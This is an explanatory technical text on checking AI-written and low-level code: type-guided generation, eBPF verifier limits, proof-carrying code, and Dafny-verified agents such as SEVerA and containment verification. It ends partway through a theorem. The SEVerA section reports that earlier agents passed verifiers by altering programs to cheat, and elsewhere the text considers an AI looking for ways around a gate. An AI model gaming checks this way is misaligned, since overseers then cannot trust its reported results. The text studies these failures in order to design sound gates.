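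A gate still needs a final compiler check. Mündler and colleagues' software covers only part of TypeScript, and a model that cannot use its most likely token sometimes keeps generating without finishing the program. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities for the next token, whereas a compiler can check code from any source. If all code must pass the compiler before it is accepted, a bug in the software that guides the model can waste attempts but cannot get a badly typed program accepted.

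In Pact, a 2026 language for agent workflows, the plan an agent makes before acting is a program in which each step has a type. A step can consult a person, call a tool or query the model. While the plan is running, the model can generate new types, workflows and policies, and Pact checks each one against the surrounding program as soon as the model produces it. Its designers call this *gradual validation*. They report that Pact, which can also recover from failed checks, reduced the model's output by a factor of almost three and halved the running time compared with plans that rely on assertions.

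In LACUNA, the expected type of a snippet is fixed before the model writes the snippet. In Pact, the model may also write the type. A successful check then shows only that the code matches the type the model wrote. For example, if the model defines a payment as any number, the check allows a negative payment.

Other rules concern the order of actions, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it pays. Whether a program follows such a rule may depend on what happens while it runs. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks these rules before the program starts where possible, and uses a run-time monitor for the remaining cases.

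### Changing a program that is already running

A LACUNA agent can improve one of its functions by writing a new version with the same name and type. Later `agent` calls use the new version, but in Scala's interactive shell, existing functions that call the old version keep calling it. *L3M* avoids mixing versions by loading new tools only when the agent restarts, but some programs, such as air-traffic control systems, cannot simply restart.

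*Mutatis Mutandis* (Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues, 2005) presents type rules for updating such programs while they run. One problem is that data the program has already stored may not fit the new code. For example, the retry rule might store each delay as a single number, while the AI's new version expects a minimum and a maximum. The type rules require the update to include a function that converts old values to the new type, which might turn a delay of 10 into a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 10.

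Old code may also be in the middle of a task when the update arrives. Stoyle and colleagues describe an operating system with a function called `dispatch`, which looks up the handler for a network request and then calls it with three inputs. An update adds a fourth input for security information. If it takes effect between the lookup and the call, the old `dispatch` passes three inputs to a handler that now needs four. The update is safe just after the call, because the old `dispatch` doesn't use the handler again and the next request goes to the new version.

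To prevent such errors, Stoyle and colleagues' analysis determines which types the old code still relies on after each point where an update could take effect. The program then rejects any update that would change one of those types at that point. In later experiments with type-safe updates, this kind of check prevented most failures, and choosing the update points by hand prevented all of them.

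Most changes to a program don't affect its types. Between two versions of BIND, which translates internet names into addresses, 890 of 3,214 functions changed, but only 28 changed their type. For the other 862, matching types are no evidence that the new function is correct. Suppose the AI changes the retry rule from seconds to milliseconds. A stored delay of 10 is still a valid number, so the type checker accepts it, but the job now waits 10 milliseconds instead of 10 seconds.

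An AI can also change the stored data directly. In *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) study language models that repair the data of a crashed program so that the program can keep running. Their system requires the model to write its repairs in a restricted version of Python, then traces whether the changed data could reach operations that developers have marked as protected. It warned of this possibility in 17.4% of the runs that had otherwise passed. Type checking would not be enough here, because a repaired account number can have the right type but belong to the wrong customer.

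### Wrong answers and endless calls

The two drafts of the retry rule, `abs(h) rem 60` and `abs(h rem 60)`, both take and return a whole number. A type checker therefore accepts both, even though the first can return −8. LACUNA wouldn't prompt the model to try again, because it does so only when the compiler reports an error.

Zhao and colleagues suggest adding conditions to the expected type, making it a *refinement type*. The developer could then ask for a whole number between 0 and 59, much as a contract on a model call can restrict the model's answer. Before accepting the code, the checker would have to prove that the result always lies in this range. Ordinary type checking cannot do that, so the checker would also need a tool such as an SMT solver.

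Types also don't limit how long an agent runs. The code for one `agent` call can contain further calls, whose code can contain more, and each snippet can pass the type check. LACUNA lets the developer limit how deeply calls nest, and Zhao and colleagues set this limit to 128 levels for BrowseComp-Plus. But a depth limit still allows many calls. If every call makes two more, ten levels contain 1,023 calls. Zhao and colleagues therefore also stopped work on each question after ten minutes. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what its code has already done.

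## How does a checker prove low-level code safe, and what happens when it cannot?

A single wrong number or endless loop in the kernel, the core of an operating system, can crash the whole machine. Linux still lets developers add small programs to its kernel, for example to filter network traffic or to decide which job the processor runs next. Developers usually write these programs in C or Rust and compile them to eBPF, a restricted *bytecode* (a simple instruction set that the kernel translates into the processor's own instructions). When someone loads such a program, a checker inside the kernel called the eBPF verifier analyses the bytecode and rejects the program unless it can show that the program is safe.

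"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. According to Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, the verifier is supposed to establish that a program

- uses only memory that it may access, and treats the data there as the right type;
- always finishes;
- affects the kernel only through a fixed set of *helper functions*, and gives back any lock or memory it gets from them;
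- never overflows the kernel's small stack or does anything undefined, such as dividing by zero.

A program can meet all these conditions and still do its job badly. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) added eBPF programs and a similar verifier to NCCL, a library that moves data between graphics processors. The verifier accepted seven safe test programs and rejected seven unsafe ones, each with a different kind of bug. But it also accepted a policy that forced all data through a single channel, which cut throughput by 87–95%.

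NCCLbpf can also replace a policy while a job is running. It verifies and compiles the new version while the old one keeps working, then switches to the new one in about a microsecond. If the new version fails the check, the old one stays in place.

Jia and colleagues treat the kernel's eBPF verifier as protection against programming mistakes, since in practice only administrators load eBPF programs. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, calls it a security boundary that must handle untrusted programs. Fink's description fits a gate for AI-written code better if the AI might look for ways around the check.

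### Ranges and known bits

A type checker cannot distinguish the two drafts of the retry rule, but a checker that tracks ranges can. It uses *abstract interpretation*, running through the program with sets of possible values instead of actual ones. The simplest kind of set is an interval, defined by its lowest and highest values.

The checker accepts the corrected draft, `abs(h rem 60)`, because its result lies in the interval [0, 59].

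In the faulty draft, `abs(h) rem 60`, the absolute value can be −2,147,483,648 or any number from 0 to 2,147,483,647. An interval cannot have gaps, so the smallest one that contains all these values is the full 32-bit range. The checker therefore computes [−59, 59] as the interval for the remainder and rejects the draft because that interval includes negative numbers.

The only negative delay the faulty draft can produce is −8, but the interval also contains −59, which never occurs. Abstract interpretation may add impossible values, but it must include every possible one. So if every value in the interval is safe, every value that can occur is safe too, which makes the method sound.

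The eBPF verifier also records whether each bit of a number is 0, 1 or unknown. If an instruction keeps only the third bit from the right and sets all others to 0, the result is either 0 or 4. The interval [0, 4] also contains 1, 2 and 3, but the known bits rule them out.

The verifier follows the different paths through a program and narrows the intervals at each branch. After the line `if (n < 0) return 0`, for example, the interval for `n` starts at 0. Twenty independent branches in a row give 1,048,576 paths, so the verifier skips the rest of a path when it reaches a state it has already found safe. If it has analysed a million instructions without finishing, it rejects the program.

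### A safe program that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that this method cannot handle. The program collects two stack traces, which are lists of the functions that are currently running, and stores them one after the other in a buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form, it has three lines:

`usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...)`

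`if (usize < 0) return 0`

`ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...)`

The helper function `bpf_get_stack` writes a trace to a given place and takes the maximum length as an input. It returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if there was an error. The first call may fill the whole buffer. The second call starts where the first trace ended, and may use only the space that is left:

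| Length of first trace (`usize`) | Second write starts at | Space left | Second write ends at byte, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The second write can never go beyond byte 800, because `usize + (800 - usize)` is always 800. The verifier, however, calculates with intervals. After the second line, it knows that `usize` lies in [0, 800], and it works out the rest from there:

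- Start of the second write: [0, 800]
- Maximum length: [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800]
- End of the second write: [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

The program could reach byte 1600 only if `usize` were 800 when it calculates the start and 0 when it calculates the length. The verifier doesn't detect this contradiction because it stores the start and the length as separate intervals and doesn't record that both depend on `usize`, so it rejects the program. The developer could satisfy the interval check by making the buffer 1,600 bytes long, but the program would never use the second half.

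A verifier that tracks which bits of a value are known can also lose the connection between the unknown ones. The Linux patch proposal *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) gives an example in which a program copies the first bit of a random 32-bit number into all 32 positions, so the result is either all zeros or all ones. Another instruction then turns this into either 0 or −134. If the result were −136, the program would read a register that holds no value yet, which eBPF forbids. That never happens, but the verifier treats each unknown bit as independent, and some combination of them gives −136.

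More precise methods exist, such as *relational* analysis, which can record facts about two values together, for example that the start and the length add up to 800. Cai and colleagues consider such methods impractical inside the kernel because they take too long and need much more code. This code would also become part of the trusted base.

### What false rejections cost

To find out how developers deal with false rejections, Jia and colleagues searched the change logs of popular eBPF projects, including Cilium, Aya and Katran. They found 72 changes that developers had made because of problems with the verifier. In all 72 cases, the original program was safe. Jia and colleagues sorted the workarounds into five groups:

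| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeds the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Getting the compiler to produce bytecode that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewriting code so that the verifier can keep track of values | 15 |
| Avoiding bugs in the verifier | 9 |
| Writing a new version of a standard function | 1 |

(The counts add up to 74, perhaps because Jia and colleagues also discuss two problems from other projects.)

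The study shows how much the workarounds can distort a program. BMC, which speeds up the data store Memcached, conceptually needs two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven and restrict the size of the data it can handle. In Cilium, the compiler had turned a correct memory access into bytecode that the verifier analysed incorrectly, so the developers wrote that access by hand in assembly. Whether a program passes can also depend on the compiler's settings, and many eBPF programs pass only at one particular level of optimisation. The study covered only changes that followed a rejection, so it doesn't show what share of safe programs the verifier rejects.

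A compiler can cause the verifier to reject a safe program, as happened with a program that Sun analysed from the monitoring tool Inspektor Gadget. The program checks that a number is at most 499 before using it as a position in a table of 501 bytes. The compiled version checks a copy of the number but then uses the original. The verifier narrows the copy's range to [0, 499] but still allows the original to be as high as 511, so it reports an access outside the table.

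Developers also get little help from the error messages. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that the message reports where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost the information needed for the proof. In the buffer example, the verifier stops at the second call to `bpf_get_stack`, but it loses the connection with `usize` earlier, when the program calculates the remaining space. An AI that uses error messages to repair its drafts would have the same difficulty, and might add a useless check at the second call or remove a feature that was never unsafe.

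### Relying on the source language

Rex, which Jia and colleagues built, does not use the eBPF verifier. Developers write kernel programs in Rust, a general-purpose language whose compiler enforces memory safety except in sections marked `unsafe`. Rex forbids these sections and gives programs access to the kernel only through a safe interface. Developers therefore have to satisfy only the compiler, whose error messages refer to the code they wrote.

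Rex leaves some checks until the program runs. A Rust version of the buffer program could request the unused part of the buffer, and Rust would then check that this part lies within the 800 bytes. Rex also monitors a program's stack use, and a timer stops programs that run too long. When Rex stops a program, it releases the program's locks and other resources. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Rex programs were about as fast as eBPF programs.

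With Rex, the kernel no longer examines the compiled program, so the Rust compiler and its tools become part of the trusted base. A gate that used Rex for AI-written code would have to compile the source itself, because a binary supplied by the AI might not have come from the Rust compiler. Rex also can't guarantee in advance that a program will finish.

A small domain-specific language (DSL) can avoid most false rejections and still keep the verifier. Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, argue that every valid program in a DSL for kernel extensions should compile to bytecode that passes the verifier. Programmers would then never have to understand the verifier. The paper shows that three existing DSLs are compatible with this aim. A mistake in the DSL's compiler may lead to a rejection, but kernel safety doesn't depend on the compiler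 being correct, because the verifier still checks its output.

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) takes a similar approach with a policy language called BPFence. One example rule protects against attackers moving between machines. If a process has read a private login key and then connected to another machine's login service, it may not start any other program. BPFence compiles the rule into eBPF programs that keep a record of earlier events, and Galletta limited what the language can express so that these programs pass the verifier.

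### Proof-carrying code

Another way to deal with a weak checker is to ask the program's author for a proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this *proof-carrying code*. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. The author, who may be anyone, sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed.

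In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A process may install code that reads its own entry, but the code may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a process submits code that reads the tag, skips to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise changes the data word. The kernel goes through the instructions from last to first and builds a formula that states what must be true for every memory access to be safe:

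`may_read(tag) and (tag ≠ 0 implies may_write(data))`

Both parts follow directly from the policy, so the proof is short. Now suppose that someone removes the test of the tag but leaves the proof as it was. The kernel builds its formula from the altered code and gets a different one:

`may_read(tag) and may_write(data)`

If someone alters a program and the old proof doesn't prove the formula for the altered version, the kernel rejects it. If the proof still works, the altered program is also safe. The kernel therefore doesn't need a signature or any information about who wrote the code.

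Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. They wrote the filters by hand in DEC Alpha assembly language. The kernel checked each proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without additional checks. The filters were faster than those made with the safe methods available at the time, including the original Berkeley Packet Filter, from which eBPF gets its name.

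Finding the proofs was the difficult part. Necula and Lee could generate them automatically for the packet filters, which contain no loops. For a program with a loop, the programmer also has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start of every round. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the example of an assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. No method can find a suitable invariant for every loop, but once the programmer supplies one, the proof only needs to show that it is true at the start and that each round preserves it.

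### Proofs for rejected eBPF programs

An earlier project, ExoBPF, applied proof-carrying code to eBPF, but Cai and colleagues report that its proofs became very large and that the project ended. The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which Sun proposed to the Linux developers in November 2025, needs much less proof. The verifier first tries its usual analysis and asks for a proof only where that analysis fails. For the buffer program, this works as follows:

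1. The verifier stops at the second write, because it cannot show that the write ends at byte 800 or earlier. Call this safety condition C.
2. It goes back over the instructions that led there and records the exact calculation instead of intervals. If `u` stands for the length of the first trace, the second write ends at `u + (800 - u)`. The verifier also records what must be true for the program to get this far, which is that `u` lies between 0 and 800. Call this path condition P.
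3. It combines the two into the formula "P and not C", which describes a run that reaches the second write and goes beyond the buffer.
4. It sends the formula to a program outside the kernel, which passes it to cvc5, an SMT solver. If the formula has no solution, cvc5 returns a proof of this, called a *refutation*.
5. A small checker in the kernel goes through the refutation. If every step is valid, the verifier accepts the write and continues with the rest of the program.

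The formula for the buffer program is:

`0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 - u) > 800`

Without the technical details, the refutation has four steps:

1. Assume that the formula is true for some `u`. Its second part then says that `u + (800 - u) > 800`.
2. The two `u`s cancel, so `u + (800 - u) = 800`. (This is also true in the processor's wrap-around arithmetic.)
3. Replacing the left-hand side with 800 gives `800 > 800`.
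4. This is false, so no such `u` exists and the write is safe.

The actual proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps are there because the program handles the start of the second write partly as a 32-bit and partly as a 64-bit number. cvc5 produced a 715-step proof for the program with the impossible −136.

Each proof step names a rule and the earlier steps it relies on. The checker only has to confirm that the rule was applied correctly, without finding the step itself. Under one rule, for example, "A" follows from "A and B". There are 50 rules, and developers can add another without affecting the existing ones. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for solvers. Cai and colleagues still found 13 bugs in it, some of which let false proofs through, and built a verified replacement.

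With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79%. This is weak evidence of how often the method would help in everyday use. Sun produced 1,588 files by compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings, and said he cut these to 512 by removing files that led the verifier through the same analysis. The kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov noted that many of the failures were still similar, and Sun agreed that they often had similar causes.

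Checking the proofs takes little time. Sun's largest proof, at 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds to check. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, 98.6% of proofs took 12 to 13 millionths of a second. These times don't include the search for the proof, which takes place outside the kernel.

BCF pauses the verifier while the solver works. Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, moves this work to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier to find where the kernel's verifier will need proofs, then stores them all in the program file. The machine that loads the program then doesn't need a solver. But if the copy differs from the kernel's verifier, a stored proof may be for the wrong condition, and the kernel will then reject the program.

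Other systems require developers to supply reasoning that a solver cannot. In Wu, Feng and colleagues' *VEP* (2025), developers annotate their C code to explain why it is correct. A verifier outside the kernel uses these annotations, and a smaller checker examines the resulting proof for the bytecode. According to Fink, the standard Linux verifier still has to both find and check the arguments for a program's safety.

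### Leaving the proof to the AI

In BCF, the kernel doesn't trust cvc5. If the solver has a bug or an attacker has replaced it, the worst result should be an invalid proof, which the kernel rejects. An AI could take the solver's place or work alongside it. It could write the loop invariants that Necula's method needs or the annotations for VEP, or try several versions of a program until it finds one it can prove safe. A mistake by the AI would waste time but wouldn't let an unsafe program pass, as long as the trusted base is correct.

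When the AI supplies the proof and the gate only checks it, the gate can stay the same as AI systems get better at finding proofs. If the gate has to find its own proof that a program is safe, it must become more complex to accept more complex programs, and every addition may introduce a bug. Leaving the proof to the AI also means that rejections of safe programs depend less on the gate's limits and more on the AI's skill.

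The AI must not choose what it has to prove. In BCF, the kernel builds the formula from the submitted program, and the checker confirms that the proof refutes exactly this formula. If the AI could also supply the formula, it could choose one that is easy to refute but unrelated to the program. The gate also needs limits on proof size and checking time, so that an author cannot block it with an enormous proof.

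Cai and colleagues used AI in this way to develop their replacement for BCF's checker. They decided what the new checker should guarantee and which theorems would express this. The AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon then helped write the code and the proofs in Lean. The two longest proofs, which connect the C code to its specification and bound its running time and memory use, together have more than 65,000 lines. Lean checks every line, so readers can learn what the proofs guarantee from the theorems and definitions without following the AI's arguments.

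## How can a program that calls a neural network be verified?

A proof in Lean is a finished text, so the checker can go through every line before anyone relies on it. An agent that calls a language model while it runs is harder to check, because its code may contain a line such as `reply = model(prompt)`, which doesn't determine what `reply` will be. The same prompt can produce different replies, and nobody can yet work out from a large model's weights which replies are impossible. Developers also often change the weights by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples of a task, so a fact about the model today may later be false. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the randomness of language models and their use of ordinary prose.

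Two methods prove properties of the code that surrounds the model rather than the model itself. SEVerA checks each answer while the agent runs and replaces answers that break a rule. Containment verification lets the model request any action and proves that the surrounding framework carries out only permitted ones.

### Contracts in Dafny

Both methods use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny function can have a contract, which consists of preconditions and postconditions. A precondition, marked `requires`, states what must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what the function then guarantees. In *deductive verification*, the verifier turns the program and its contracts into logical formulas and tries to prove them.

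*AxDafny* (2026) uses the example of a function that adds up the whole numbers from 0 to `n`. Its contract could be:

`requires n >= 0`

`ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2`

The function sets `i` and `s` to 0. As long as `i` is less than `n`, it raises `i` by 1 and adds the new `i` to `s`. Dafny cannot run this loop for every `n`, so the author supplies an invariant:

`0 <= i <= n && s == i * (i + 1) / 2`

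Dafny then has three things to prove:

1. The invariant is true at the start. Both `i` and `s` are 0, and 0 × 1 / 2 is 0.
2. Each round preserves it. If `s` was i(i + 1)/2, then adding i + 1 gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next `i`.
3. It implies the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point `i` equals `n`, so `s` is n(n + 1)/2.

Dafny uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for a counterexample to each of these. Dafny also checks that the loop ends, which this loop does because `n - i` shrinks with every iteration. If a proof fails, Dafny reports where, and the author can correct the program or add assertions, which are intermediate facts for Dafny to prove. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) warns that the complete program must verify even if each part has been proved separately. Dafny can translate the verified program into Python, Java or another common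 language.

When one function calls another, Dafny uses only the contract of the called function. The caller must satisfy the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition. Dafny could therefore verify a program that calls a neural network without analyzing the network if the call had a postcondition that always held, but a plain model call has no such postcondition.

### A contract for a model call

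Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, a project of the University of Illinois, Google and Stanford, add such a postcondition by wrapping the call in other code. The wrapped call, which they call a *formally guarded generative model*, works as follows:

1. A small program builds the prompt.
2. The model replies, and another small program extracts the answer from the reply.
3. A checker tests whether the answer satisfies the contract. If it does, the call returns it.
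4. If it doesn't, the conditions that failed go into the next prompt. In the experiments, the model had five attempts.
5. If every attempt fails, a *fallback* supplies the result. The fallback is ordinary code that doesn't use a model.

Before the agent runs, Dafny proves that the fallback satisfies the contract for every valid input. A guarded call returns either an answer that passed the checker or the fallback's result, so what it returns satisfies the contract in both cases. The checker must be able to test a single answer by calculation, so the contract cannot contain conditions such as "for all numbers".

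In one example, a small neural network chooses a number between a lower limit `l` and an upper limit `u`. If the network keeps returning numbers outside the limits, the fallback moves the last one to the nearest limit:

`min(max(l, y), u)`

With limits of 0.5 and 0.8, an answer of 3.7 becomes 0.8.

Unlike Mündler and colleagues' method, a guarded call needs only the model's finished text, so it also works with models whose developers don't release the weights. The contract applies only to the extracted answer, so the model can reason at length before answering.

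### The four stages of SEVerA

SEVerA uses a language model, called the *planner*, to write agent programs that contain guarded calls. People supply the specification for the whole agent, a library of functions with contracts, some training examples, and a way to score the results. SEVerA then goes through four stages.

During ideation, the planner proposes guarded calls for the task, each with its own contract, prompt-building program and fallback. Dafny rejects a proposal if it cannot prove that the fallback satisfies the contract.

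During search, the planner writes an agent program in a restricted subset of Dafny that has numbers, text, truth values, lists, conditions, loops and function calls. The program can call a model only through guarded calls.

Dafny checks that the program always finishes and that it satisfies the specification for every valid input. If Dafny runs out of time, the program counts as rejected. The planner receives the errors and tries again.

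In the learning stage, SEVerA adjusts the model's weights to improve the agent's score and to make more answers pass their contracts. It skips this stage if the weights are not accessible.

SEVerA then runs the agent on the training examples, reports the failures to the planner and starts again. After ten rounds, it returns the verified agent with the highest score. Unlike the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a SEVerA agent doesn't run until Dafny accepts it.

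Fine-tuning doesn't invalidate the proof, because the proof already covers every possible set of weights. If `θ` stands for the weights, Dafny has established:

`for every θ and every valid input x, the agent's output satisfies the specification`

Training only picks one `θ`. It can change how often the model's answers pass the checker, and so how often the fallback runs, but no `θ` can make a guarded call return an answer that breaks its contract. A gate for code can check little about a weights file, but this design doesn't depend on such checks.

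The planner writes the contracts for the individual calls, but people write the specification for the whole agent. A weak contract on one call therefore doesn't reduce what the AI has to prove, and only makes the proof harder. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), a fixed module similarly declares the contracts, the AI supplies the implementation, and Dafny verifies the combined program before compiling it.

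### A worked example

One of Banerjee and colleagues' tasks is to find the formula behind a set of noisy measurements. The true formula, which the planner doesn't see, is `sqrt(1.23 * max(x, 0))`. The specification gives a lower bound for every `x` from 0 upwards:

- if `x ≤ 1`, the result must be at least `x^0.8`;
- if `x ≥ 1`, the result must be at least `sqrt(x)`.

The planner first wrote `a * x + b`, where two guarded networks supply `a` and `b`, each between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected this program because the proof has to hold for every value the networks could return. The program satisfies both bounds when `a = b = 1`, but if both networks return 0, the result at `x = 1` is 0, and it must be at least 1.

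The next program returns 0 if `x` is 0 or less, and otherwise:

`a * x^d`, with `a` between 1 and 1.5 and `d` between 0.5 and 0.8

This program satisfies the specification for all permitted values of `a` and `d`:

- At `x = 0`, the result is 0, and 0 to the power 0.8 is also 0.
- Between 0 and 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller power. Since `d` is at most 0.8, `x^d` is at least `x^0.8`. Multiplying by `a` cannot make it smaller, because `a` is at least 1.
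- From 1 upwards, a larger exponent gives a larger power. Since `d` is at least 0.5, `x^d` is at least `x^0.5`, which is `sqrt(x)`. Again, multiplying by `a` cannot make it smaller.

The limits are only just strict enough for the proof to hold. At `x = 4`, the bound is 2, and the program returns exactly 2 if `a` is 1 and `d` is 0.5. At `x = 0.25`, the bound is about 0.330, and the program returns exactly the bound if `a` is 1 and `d` is 0.8. The proof does not use the upper limit of 1.5 for `a`.

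Training began only after that. It produced `a = 1.11` and `d = 0.503`, close to the true values of about 1.109 and 0.5. At `x = 4`, the trained program returns about 2.229, and the true formula gives 2.218.

### What the experiments found

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four kinds of task. In two collections of Dafny programs, HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent has to add the invariants and assertions that a program needs to pass the verifier. Earlier agents sometimes passed the verifier by changing the program itself, for instance the starting value of a variable, so SEVerA's specification allows the agent only to add annotations.

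The agent that the planner wrote for this task shows how guarded calls fit into a larger proof. It keeps its best attempt in a variable, `best`, which starts out as the original program. The loop invariant is that `best` differs from the original only in its annotations. This is true at the start because the two programs are identical, and it stays true because every new attempt comes from a guarded call whose contract contains the same condition. The agent can therefore return `best` at any time.

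On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, every tool call must follow company policy. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent must answer with a well-formed formula. For each test, the table compares SEVerA with the earlier system that Banerjee and colleagues used as the main baseline. The last column gives the share of cases in which a fallback produced the final output.

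| Test | Earlier system | SEVerA | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 42.2% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

SEVerA's outputs never violated the specification in any of these tests. On the fourth kind of task, finding formulas, it produced a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. PySR, a widely used tool for such problems, returned formulas that broke the bounds in 22 of 35.

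Some of the test sets were small. SEVerA succeeded on 20 of the 38 airline tasks, against 15 for Agent-C, a hand-written agent that used the same model, Qwen3-8B. SEVerA with Qwen3-8B also beat Agent-C with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 47.3%, but only by about two tasks.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the better scores mainly to the specification, which rules out shortcuts and so pushes the planner towards better agents. When they left the specification out, SEVerA's score on HumanEvalDafny fell to 84.8%. But in another experiment, where the model wasn't told which conditions its last answer had failed, the score was 88.8%, only slightly above the earlier system's 86.9%. Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to depend on good error messages, which an agent could have without any proof.

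The learning stage ran for only two of the four kinds of task. Claude's weights weren't available for the Dafny programs, and training on the long conversations of τ²-bench would have cost too much. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised the score from 53.2% to 66.0%. Training only for correct answers gave 61.7%, and training only for answers that pass their contracts gave 55.3%. There were no violations before or after training, as the theorem predicts.

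The finished agents don't take an especially large amount of time or tokens to run. On HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per program, compared with 9.8 for a single request to Claude, and used about three times as many tokens. On τ²-bench it was faster than Agent-C. These figures don't include finding and training the agent. The specifications don't limit tokens, model calls or running time, although Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding such limits.

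### What "no violations" means

On GSM-Symbolic, the specification requires only that an answer be a well-formed formula. All of SEVerA's answers met this requirement, but a third were wrong. On the airline tasks, every tool call followed the policy, but the agent solved only about half of the customers' problems.

Agent-C also had no violations on τ²-bench, because both systems use the same policy checker to block forbidden calls at run time. The Dafny proof also shows that an agent program written by an AI always goes through the checker, which matters if the planner rewrites the program every round.

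The proof also depends on *axioms*, statements that Dafny accepts without proof. The user has to supply them for powers and square roots, because Dafny has no built-in rules for either. Suppose the user in the regression example had reversed the rule for numbers up to 1, so that a larger exponent gave a larger power, as it does for numbers above 1. Dafny would then accept the program `a * x^d` with `d` between 0.8 and 1. At `x = 0.25`, this program can return 0.25, which is below the bound of 0.330. The guard wouldn't catch the error, because it checks only that `a` and `d` are within their limits.

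Even a correct axiom may not hold in the running program. According to its contract in the library, `sqrt(x)` returns a number whose square is exactly `x`. Computers usually round such numbers, and in standard double-precision arithmetic the square of the computed root of 2 is 2.0000000000000004. An error this small rarely matters, but the proof assumes there is no error.

The same is true of the checkers that appear in contracts. Banerjee and colleagues report that earlier tools, which compared Dafny programs as text, missed some of the changes agents had made to cheat. If the specification had used one of those tools, Dafny would still have accepted the agent, and the official number of violations would still have been zero. SEVerA also assumes that library functions always finish and have no side effects, and that Dafny translates the verified program into Python correctly.

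### When the fallback is safe but useless

A guarded call that always used its fallback would satisfy its contract. For the Dafny programs, the fallback returns the original program without annotations. For customer service, it transfers the customer to a human, and an agent that did only this would solve about 5% of the tasks on τ²-bench. For mathematics problems, it answers "0", which would never be correct on GSM-Symbolic.

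On the airline tasks, a fallback produced the final output of SEVerA's agents in more than a fifth of cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. A transfer to a human is reasonable if someone is there to answer. The answer "0" is worse, because it looks like any other number, and a program that used it to calculate a bill would charge nothing. Banerjee and colleagues mention an alternative in which the guarded call raises an error for the surrounding program to handle.

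The SEVerA paper also proves that, under certain conditions, its method can always find a verified agent that scores at least as well as the model alone. One condition is that any output that satisfies the specification scores higher than any output that violates it. On τ²-bench, this would mean that transferring a customer to a human is always better than solving the problem with a small breach of policy. A company might disagree for some of its rules, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

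### Letting the model return anything

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, don't check the model's answers for quality or try to improve them. They verify the *agentic framework*, the software that receives the model's requests and carries them out. In their Dafny code, the model is a function without a body:

`method GetActionFromLLM(...) returns (action: Action)`

The type `Action` lists everything the model can request from the framework. Since the function has no body and no postcondition, Dafny must assume that it could return any value of this type. This treatment is usually called *havoc*. A successful proof therefore holds whether the model is helpful, makes random mistakes or is trying to cause harm.

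Take a framework that may read files only in one folder, the workspace. When the model requests a file, the framework applies this rule:

`if inside(path, workspace) then read(path) else do nothing`

Dafny must check two cases. If the path is inside the workspace, the framework reads a permitted file; otherwise, it reads nothing. The framework therefore never reads a file outside the workspace, and the proof doesn't depend on why the model chose the path.

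Moon and Varshney's theorem extends this argument to a complete framework and to any number of steps. It compares two descriptions of the framework. The *abstract model* is a short description that contains only what matters for safety, and the *operational model* follows the actual framework in more detail. In both, an action by the AI leads from one state to the next and produces an event, such as reading a file. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. A policy states which combinations of state, action, event and next state are acceptable. The theorem has these assumptions:

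1. The abstract model follows its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two models start in matching states.
3. Whenever their states match and the operational model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
4. If the step in the abstract model follows the abstract policy, the matching step in the operational model follows the operational policy.

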